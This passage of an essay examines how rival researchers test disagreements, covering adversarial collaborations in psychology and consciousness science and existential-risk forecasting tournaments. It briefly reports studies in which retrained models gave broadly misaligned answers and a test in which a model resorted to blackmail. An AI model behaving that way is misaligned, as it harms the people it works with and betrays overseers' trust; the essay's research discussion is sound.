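Researchers can agree that the result was surprising and still disagree about whether it should worry them more. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, noted that Yudkowsky, among others, had read it as good news, because if a little bad training makes a model broadly bad, a little good training might make it broadly good. Evans was wary of this reading, partly because the failure to foresee the effect suggests that researchers do not understand how models generalise. Both views assume that the field was surprised,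 and the recorded answers are better evidence of that than anyone's memory would be.

In the same project, the effect was smaller on questions fixed in advance. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on a set of preregistered questions and 20% of the time on the eight questions that the team selected for its main results. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples, so the effect is real on both sets, but a reader who saw only the selected questions would think it about three times as common.

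The team could not have planned the discovery itself. Evans's colleague Jan Betley came across it while testing whether models trained on insecure code could describe their own behaviour. He noticed that the models rated themselves as poorly aligned, and began asking them unrelated questions. Preregistration is for testing an idea after someone has had it. Requiring authors to label unplanned questions would still have allowed the finding, which a ban on such questions would have prevented.

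Researchers have since begun to turn such predictions into a scored task. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a forecaster estimates the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a particular type of failure. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. The paper's own forecaster does well above chance without access to the model. This kind of forecasting avoids the main weakness of the Olympiad bet, because each training run produces a result quickly and a researcher can make hundreds of predictions instead of one. The same format would suit human experts who disagree about alignment. Joint forecasts by two opposing camps would be more informative still, as when rival theorists in psychology preregister a joint experiment.

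## Joint experiments by opponents in psychology and neuroscience

Preregistration binds researchers to a test they chose themselves, which may be an easy one. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025), written by researchers who have taken part in adversarial collaborations, points out that a preregistered team is still completely free to choose its measures. A team of like-minded people may never think of the measure most likely to prove them wrong. In an adversarial collaboration, someone who expects a different result helps choose the measures.

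### From a dispute about goals to a protocol

In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting evidence on whether people work harder towards a goal they helped to set. Erez found that they did, and Latham found that it made little difference. Christopher Castille describes how they investigated the conflict in a column for SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Each read the other's studies closely, and then they listed every difference between the studies, with a third psychologist, Edwin Locke, as mediator. Some of the differences had never been published. Latham's experimenters thanked the participants and called the goal difficult but attainable, while Erez's simply told people what score to reach and how long they had.

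Latham and Erez then designed four experiments together. They concluded that a goal works as well when a supervisor assigns and explains it as when people help set it. Most of the other differences they had listed had little or no effect on performance. Their 1988 paper disclosed the experimenters' mistakes and ended with a separate commentary from each of the three, because some disagreements remained.

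The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method adversarial collaboration. He disliked the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which, he wrote in 2003, "hardly anyone ever admits an error". Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented the method as new in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Locke wrote to tell them that it was not, and a few months later they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001) to the three researchers who had used it earlier.

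Their protocol, which Kahneman drafted and the three revised after trying it, has eight steps:

1. A researcher who is tempted to publish a critique proposes joint research instead. If the two sides are far apart, they ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter, who coordinates the work, settles disputes and collects the data.
2. The two sides design a first study. Each names results that would change its mind at least a little and explains in advance how it would interpret an unwelcome result. The arbiter writes this down.
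3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication.
4. Both accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more experiment.
5. Everyone signs a single article. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, up to an agreed length.
6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other pulls out.
7. Everyone works to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
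8. The arbiter has the deciding vote on where to publish.

The second step commits people to an interpretation as well as a prediction. Christiano did something similar when he wrote down how much an Olympiad gold would change his views on AI, but he had no arbiter to hold him to it.

### Linda the bank teller

The 2001 collaboration concerned the conjunction effect, an error Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found using a description of a woman named Linda. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. They found that most people think it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is an error because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group.

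Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" misled participants. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes both groups, and participants might likewise take "bank tellers and active feminists" to include everyone in either group. He asked students in Munich to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. On average they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

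Kahneman thought that "who are" gave the answer away, so Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that this would also remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, acted as arbiter and collected the data. Each student estimated how many of 100 women like Linda belonged to one of the categories. In the first experiment, students also judged an unrelated "filler" category, high school teachers. The table gives the average estimates. There is a conjunction effect when an estimate is significantly higher than the one for bank tellers.

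| Category | One filler | No filler | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With one filler, the effect appeared, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed removing the filler, and the effect vanished for "and are", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman proposed adding more fillers and asking students to rank the categories first, and the effect came back. Each extra experiment supported the view of the man who proposed it, and none of the three researchers had expected the fillers to matter so much. Both opponents had also predicted that "who are" would remove the effect, but it did not in the first experiment.

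Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed at the end. Kahneman thought the experiments with fillers had "conclusively rejected" the explanation from ambiguous wording, though the result without fillers completely surprised him. He suggested that people think more carefully about a category when they see it alone, but admitted that he had come up with this idea afterwards. Hertwig replied that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers while barely changing the one for "and are", so an experimenter could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. Hertwig did accept that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override it.

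The fourth step of the protocol made this kind of ending likely. If each side may add an experiment after seeing the first result, the collaboration will be good at finding the conditions under which each side is right but poor at choosing between the two sides. Twenty years later, outside researchers repeated the work with a preregistered design. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, found the effect for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation, although a second character, James, produced no effect.

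### Income and happiness

Kahneman's last dispute of this kind ended better. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton reported, from more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000, by about the same amount for each equal percentage increase in income. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment, and collected 1.7 million answers.

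In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) started by agreeing that both findings were real and that Killingsworth's measure was the better one, which let them look for both patterns in the same data. They hypothesized that income stops improving well-being only for an unhappy minority. They also specified in advance that the levelling off should begin just below $100,000, which was Kahneman and Deaton's threshold adjusted for inflation.

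The table shows how steeply happiness rose with income for people at different levels of happiness, from the least happy upwards. The comparison between the columns matters more than the units.

| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

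For the least happy 15% to 20% of people, happiness rose quickly with income and then almost stopped rising. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement or depression. For people in the middle, happiness rose steadily. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Nobody had predicted this acceleration, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

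They could also explain both mistakes. The Gallup survey asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person had felt happy for much of the previous day, and most people with high incomes said yes to nearly all of them. Such questions cannot separate the happy from the very happy. Killingsworth and colleagues compare them to a memory test that every healthy patient passes, which measures dementia but not intelligence. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the levelling off among the least happy people and the acceleration among the happiest partly cancelled out.

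Of the three collaborations, this one most plausibly made its participants' judgments more accurate, because the joint account explains two results that had seemed to contradict each other. But Killingsworth analysed the data himself, whereas the 2001 protocol would have put the arbiter in charge of them, and the reanalysis used no new sample. Deaton took no part, and Killingsworth and colleagues warn readers not to assume that he agrees. The effects are small: median happiness at household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differs by about five points on a 100-point scale. Killingsworth and colleagues also say they were lucky to find such a close match between the two studies.

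### Two theories of consciousness

One adversarial collaboration tested two theories of consciousness against each other. Under integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, which its proponents express as a quantity called phi. They expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Under global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network that depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

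Leading proponents of integrated information theory, including Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, and of global neuronal workspace theory, including Stanislas Dehaene, developed opposing predictions with a group of neutral researchers called the Cogitate Consortium. They agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results.

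The 256 participants looked at clear images of faces, objects, letters and invented letters, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Only the neutral laboratories collected and analysed the data.

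| Question | Integrated information (back of the cortex) | Global workspace (prefrontal cortex) |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers tell from activity there what a person sees? | Yes, both the category of the image and its orientation | Category yes, orientation only weakly and with one method, identity no |
| What happens while the image stays on? | As predicted, some sites stayed active throughout, but information about orientation faded | A response when the image appeared, but not the predicted one when it vanished |
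| Which areas synchronise? | Only brief synchrony with early visual areas, where the theory required it to last | None on the preregistered measure, some on an exploratory one |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing response when the image disappeared as the workspace theory's most serious failure. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although prefrontal sites responded strongly when the same images appeared and visual areas responded when they vanished. Weak equipment therefore cannot easily explain the result. Integrated information theory's main failure, the lack of lasting synchrony, is easier to excuse because only 12 electrodes in that analysis were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

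The tests were also fairly easy to pass. Ferrante and colleagues call their approach lenient because success on any one tested feature was enough to avoid a failure. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long the image lasted, but this result counted in favour of integrated information theory.

The *Nature* paper ends with the consortium's comparison of the results with the agreed predictions, followed by each camp's own interpretation. The consortium declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Neither camp gave up its theory, but proponents of both are still working together. Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache co-wrote Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan to run a similar contest in monkeys and mice.

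### The quarrel outside the experiment

In September 2023, more than 100 academics signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Koch answered that it was a theory like any other and "may be empirically wrong", and the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the label inflammatory, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Mind Matters' *Leading Consciousness Theory Slammed as “Pseudoscience.” Huh?* (2023). Others feared for the field's funding. One researcher quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) warned that policymakers would take the charge to apply to all consciousness research.

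The *Nature* results did not end the argument, because the experiments did not directly test the core of either theory. Ferrante and colleagues had conceded that this mathematical core is difficult to test directly, so they tested each camp's proposal about where in the brain to look. A theorist whose proposal fails can revise the location and keep the core. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that the core claims of integrated information theory are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues reply in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the accusation reveals a crisis in the rival view, which treats consciousness as a kind of computation.

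### Whether anyone changes their mind

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 participants in adversarial collaborations, and 29, from 13 projects, answered. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought no result so far had warranted it, since both sides usually turned out to have exaggerated.

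Two opponents cannot both be right that the same results favoured them, so some of these answers may reflect myside bias. But people whose theories did well may also have been more likely to reply. The survey is also weaker because nobody recorded the participants' beliefs before the projects began, and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. Isch and colleagues also advocate the method, and their funders include the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which promotes it too.

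Most participants said the joint work was better than their other research, and none said it was worse. Of the 29, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. Several had become more sceptical of their whole field after seeing how easily a design can favour the conclusion its author expects.

The researchers writing in *American Scientist* think it matters less whether the adversaries change their minds, because the wider community judges a theory. On that view, a collaboration succeeds if outsiders can see which predictions failed. The consciousness project did this well, making the theories easier to judge without settling the debate between them.

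### Conditions for success

The three collaborations differed most in whether the opponents trusted a common measure. Killingsworth and Kahneman did, and they resolved their conflict. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to use students' estimates but found that the estimates depended on the fillers, and argued about what the fillers did. The consciousness researchers had no way to measure phi in a human brain, so they relied on signs that each theory links to consciousness only through further assumptions.

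The opponents also need conflicting predictions that someone can check soon. Mellers, for example, could test the prediction about the wording "and are" with a questionnaire. People who disagree about an AI catastrophe later this century have far fewer such predictions, which limited the collaboration on AI risk.

A trusted arbiter is the easiest of the three conditions to arrange. The arbiters in Isch and colleagues' survey paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side in separate email threads and chased people who missed deadlines. One analysed the data without knowing which condition was which. Participants advised choosing opponents carefully and writing down every agreement before starting. Latham and Erez's experience suggests it helps if the opponents do not dislike each other.

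### The case for wider use, and the objections

Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your enemies close*, argue that journals should build adversarial collaboration into peer review. Behavioural scientists have great freedom in choosing how to measure a concept, and can use it to protect a favoured theory for decades. An opponent who has to approve the measure can prevent this, while open data and preregistration do not. The *American Scientist* article proposes adding dedicated journal tracks and extra grant money. It also suggests that if a theory's leading defender declines to take part, someone with less at stake can take the place, and the defender may then prefer to join.

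Most participants in the survey found joint projects with opponents harder and slower than ordinary ones, mainly because of long arguments over definitions and methods. More than two years passed between the published plan of the consciousness experiment and its results in *Nature*. Isch and colleagues accept that the method suits a limited number of well-defined disputes. Tetlock has been especially cautious about using it in disputes with high policy stakes, where the parties belong to political camps and may demand stricter proof of one conclusion than of the other.

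Selection is harder to fix, because people who suspect their theory is weak have the most reason to refuse. The disputes that reach a joint experiment may therefore be those in which both sides have a reasonable case. This could explain why the results are so often mixed, and it means we cannot tell from past collaborations how the method would work on a theory that is simply wrong.

Opponents may also agree to test only predictions whose failure would do little damage to their theories. Suppose a reader thinks a theory is 50% likely to be true, and that a certain result would occur 90% of the time if the theory were true and 50% of the time if it were false. If the result does not appear, the likelihood ratio is 10/50, or 0.2, and the reader's estimate should fall to 17%. But if the theory implies the result only loosely, so that the result would occur 60% of the time if the theory were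 true, the ratio is 40/50 and the estimate should fall only to 44%. To address this, the Cogitate researchers weighted each prediction in advance by how central it was to the theory, but they had no formula for combining the weights.

The sceptic and the worried researcher in the blackmail dispute would run into the same problem. They could easily agree to repeat Hopman and colleagues' test, which removed one instruction from the prompt, on another model. If the rate of blackmail fell to zero, the worried researcher could say that the scenario was poor and still believe that the model is dangerous in ordinary use. The second step of the 2001 protocol would require both to tell the arbiter beforehand how much a rate of zero, or of 50%, would change their estimate of that danger. If neither rate would change it much, they would know before spending any money that they had chosen the wrong test.

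## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Unlike the consciousness researchers, people who disagree about human extinction cannot run an experiment and look at the result together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether such people could still persuade each other. The economist Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, and Josh Rosenberg run the institute. From June to October, 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources, argued about them online and revised their estimates.

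Some participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on one of the risks. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These two figures are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously. These figures come from a passage of the tournament's report quoted in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger says three superforecasters told him that they would not take part because they thought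 the experts were simply wrong. Those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

### Four stages of forecasting

Participants first wrote down their own forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. The private forecasts gave the organisers a record of where everyone started, which Isch and colleagues lacked when they asked adversarial collaborators whether anyone had changed their mind.

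Everyone forecast the main existential risks, and each person also received a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as the cost of training the largest AI model. Participants wrote millions of words explaining their forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes. This rewarded persuasion directly, which the Good Judgment Project had not done.

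### Paying people to predict each other

Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Humanity's survival would also provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person gives AI extinction by 2100 a probability of 3% and another gives it 0.38%. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second person is 99.62/97, or 1.03, so a reader who had trusted both equally would put 50.7% of their trust in the second. If humanity does not survive, the ratio would favour the first person by about 8, but no one would be alive to compare the forecasts.

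For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who came closest to the two groups' answers scored highest. Someone who put the risk at 10% but correctly predicted that the superforecasters would say about 0.4% and the experts about 3% could still earn a top score. The hope is that people who predict both groups well also understand the arguments on both sides. Hadshar cites evidence that this skill correlates with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades.

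In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. Those medians come from only 16 superforecasters and five experts, and Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small social circle who have discussed forecasts for years, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts.

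The scoring may also favour typical opinions. A person who assumes that others think as they do will score well if their view is near the middle and badly if it is extreme. Most participants gave AI extinction a low probability, so a worried person who made this common mistake lost more points than a sceptic who did. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the sceptics understood AI better.

### What the two groups said

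The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for AI at the end of the tournament:

| | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
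| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups estimated about a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes such as an asteroid, where past events provide a base rate. The experts were therefore not simply bad at estimating small probabilities.

The groups disagreed more about what AI would do to the world than about how soon powerful AI would arrive. The median dates for an advanced AI system were 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. Under that assumption, the estimates rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the experts, which still left a sixfold gap. The experts also saw a 25% chance that annual economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while the superforecasters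 put the chance at 2% to 3%.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how one asks for them. The institute put the same questions to members of the public, whose median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed these people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events, and their median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers later removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. People with settled views and practice in probability would probably change their estimates less, but this hasn't been shown. A disclosed prior of 2% is much less informative if asking differently would have produced a number thousands of times smaller.

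### Four months of argument

In the first, private stage, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio between the medians fell from 12 to 8, which Karger regards as hardly any convergence. Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts. The experts' change was equivalent to updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a half. To move from 0.38% to the experts' 3%, the superforecasters would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 in the opposite direction.

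Even the fall in the experts' median estimate may not reflect persuasion. Karger mentions that news about AI safety at the time could have reassured them. A commenter on the institute's announcement cites drop-out rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the more worried experts left early, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the tournament's own report, left the lack of convergence as its most puzzling scientific question. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) proposed an answer in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They find the result less puzzling if the participants were boundedly rational rather than Bayesian agents who carefully weighed evidence about the distant future. Boundedly rational participants would have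 had limited time and attention, and would have looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. These people also overestimated how high other participants' long-range AI forecasts would be.

This is a form of myside bias that should grow as the date when forecasts can be checked gets further away. If that is right, asking people to exchange arguments about 2100 will do little unless they also answer questions that resolve soon.

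The rival explanation is that both sides reasoned well from incompatible priors. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians who share a prior cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. The theorem does not apply to people whose priors differ, and here both priors had some support. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried than most, recalls that many colleagues saw AI in 2022 as another round of hype. He found this easy to understand in someone who knew the field from headlines, since people had been overstating its progress for decades. An expert who thinks of AI as a new kind of agent will not accept earlier technologies as the right comparison. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests a general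 worldview about how fragile civilisation is.

The forecasting patterns only partly separate the two explanations. Extreme long-range forecasts alongside ordinary short-range ones fit both. Someone who expects steady progress and someone who expects steady progress until machines overtake people will agree about 2024 and disagree widely about 2100, even if neither is biased. The overestimates of other people's forecasts are harder to explain by priors about AI, because they concerned what other participants thought at the time. They are good evidence that the most worried people misjudged how widely others shared their concern, but they do not show that 3% was too high.

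The published evidence also concerns only the worried side. The superforecasters had no more feedback on events in 2100 than the experts did, and they moved no closer to the experts' views. If a lack of feedback encourages people to confirm what they already believe, it should have affected the superforecasters too.

Participants blamed the format. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. He also admitted that in 2022 he could not explain his reasons for expecting fast progress in a way that would convince sceptics. Others said that replies took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Karger remembers an expert who cited the philosopher Toby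 Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster who answered that this was one man's opinion, not evidence. Poor discussion could leave even unbiased people with compatible priors far apart, and the institute ran its 2023 follow-up partly to test whether closer engagement would help.

My reading of this evidence would be too strong if it chose one cause.

Priors that far apart would have kept the groups divided after any reasonable amount of argument, and myside bias would have led each side to overrate its own arguments. To measure the bias, the organisers would have needed each person's likelihood ratio for an argument, ideally recorded before the person knew which side it favoured.

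### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

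| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad is close to Christiano's 8%, so his forecast was ordinary for an informed person in 2022. The four results all reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than expected, so they are not independent. Multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the fair ratio is much nearer to that of a single question.

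The experts' lead disappeared over the full set of questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only about AI. Their success there may therefore come partly from specialists' general tendency to expect a lot from their own field.

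Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than any difference between experts and superforecasters, but the median still did not outperform the rule that extended the current trend.

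### Whom to trust about 2100

People cite superforecasters on extinction because of their record on short-range questions, assuming that the skill carries over to long-range ones. The 2025 scoring allowed a first look at whether accurate forecasters even agree about long-run risk. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. If the most accurate quarter had put AI extinction at 5% and the least accurate at 0.5%, an outsider would have had some reason to lean towards the higher figure. Instead, knowing that someone forecast the last three years well tells an outsider almost nothing about whether that person is worried or sceptical, and even less about which view is right.

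This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it does not support the experts' 3% either. The test also had little chance of finding a link. Karger and his colleagues found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made nearly the same short-range forecasts, so the results could not favour either group by much. Karger had predicted in 2024 that the scoring would give unclear results for this reason.

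A few questions that resolve in 2030 should better distinguish the two groups' forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09.

Until then, Karger advises in Rodriguez and Harris, a decision-maker should test a decision with both numbers. If the choice is the same at 0.3% and at 3%, nobody has to decide which group to trust. If it changes, the decision-maker should be less confident in it. Hadshar reports that, despite their tenfold disagreement about the probability, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks.

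### Asking the same people again

The tournament recorded how participants' views changed during four months of argument, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, tracks how views change as events unfold. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public who answer new questions every month.

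In the first wave, panelists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The eighth wave repeated the question nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves.

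| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Both groups' average forecasts rose, and the gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any organised debate. This is consistent with events persuading forecasters better than arguments do, though the panel had no comparison group and the question was not about danger. Individual forecasts changed more than the averages suggest. Over the same nine months, 15% of people raised their forecast by more than a full level, while 11% lowered theirs by as much. The other 74% stayed within one level, but one level is the distance between electricity and agriculture, so some of them may also have changed their minds substantially.

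Nobody can score these updates before 2040, but other forecasts by the panel can already be compared with early results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in the eighth wave predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left to gain the remaining 18 minutes, the panel, like the tournament's forecasters, probably underestimated AI progress.

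A researcher's profession was a poor predictor of their forecasts. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on every question about the pace of AI, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce. Opinions within each profession varied widely. An author who discloses being an economist therefore gives readers much less information than one who discloses a forecast.

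The panel also showed that forecasts of other people's opinions can be misread. In one question, experts predicted what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that the world best matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, since someone may be almost certain that a candidate will win with 52% of the vote. The institute corrected the text. The distinction matters when scoring forecasts by predictions of other forecasters.

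A Delphi study lets people revise their answers after seeing other participants' anonymous answers and reasons, which removes some of the team loyalty and status pressure of an open debate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carry on as now. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems' dangerous capabilities.

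Saeri and colleagues hoped the rounds would remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions and leave only the real ones. Their headline figures are panel averages, which show where the experts ended up but not how far anyone moved between rounds. A narrower spread in the last round would also be hard to interpret without knowing whether people had learned something or drifted towards the average.

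The percentages look far more alarming than the tournament's, in which AI experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. Most of that difference probably comes from the definitions. The tournament required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line. In their introduction, they also cite the tournament as estimating roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, which was the experts' median, but they omit the superforecasters' 0.38%. A reader of the introduction will therefore not learn that the tournament's participants disagreed.

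## Eight weeks of debate between AI skeptics and the AI-concerned

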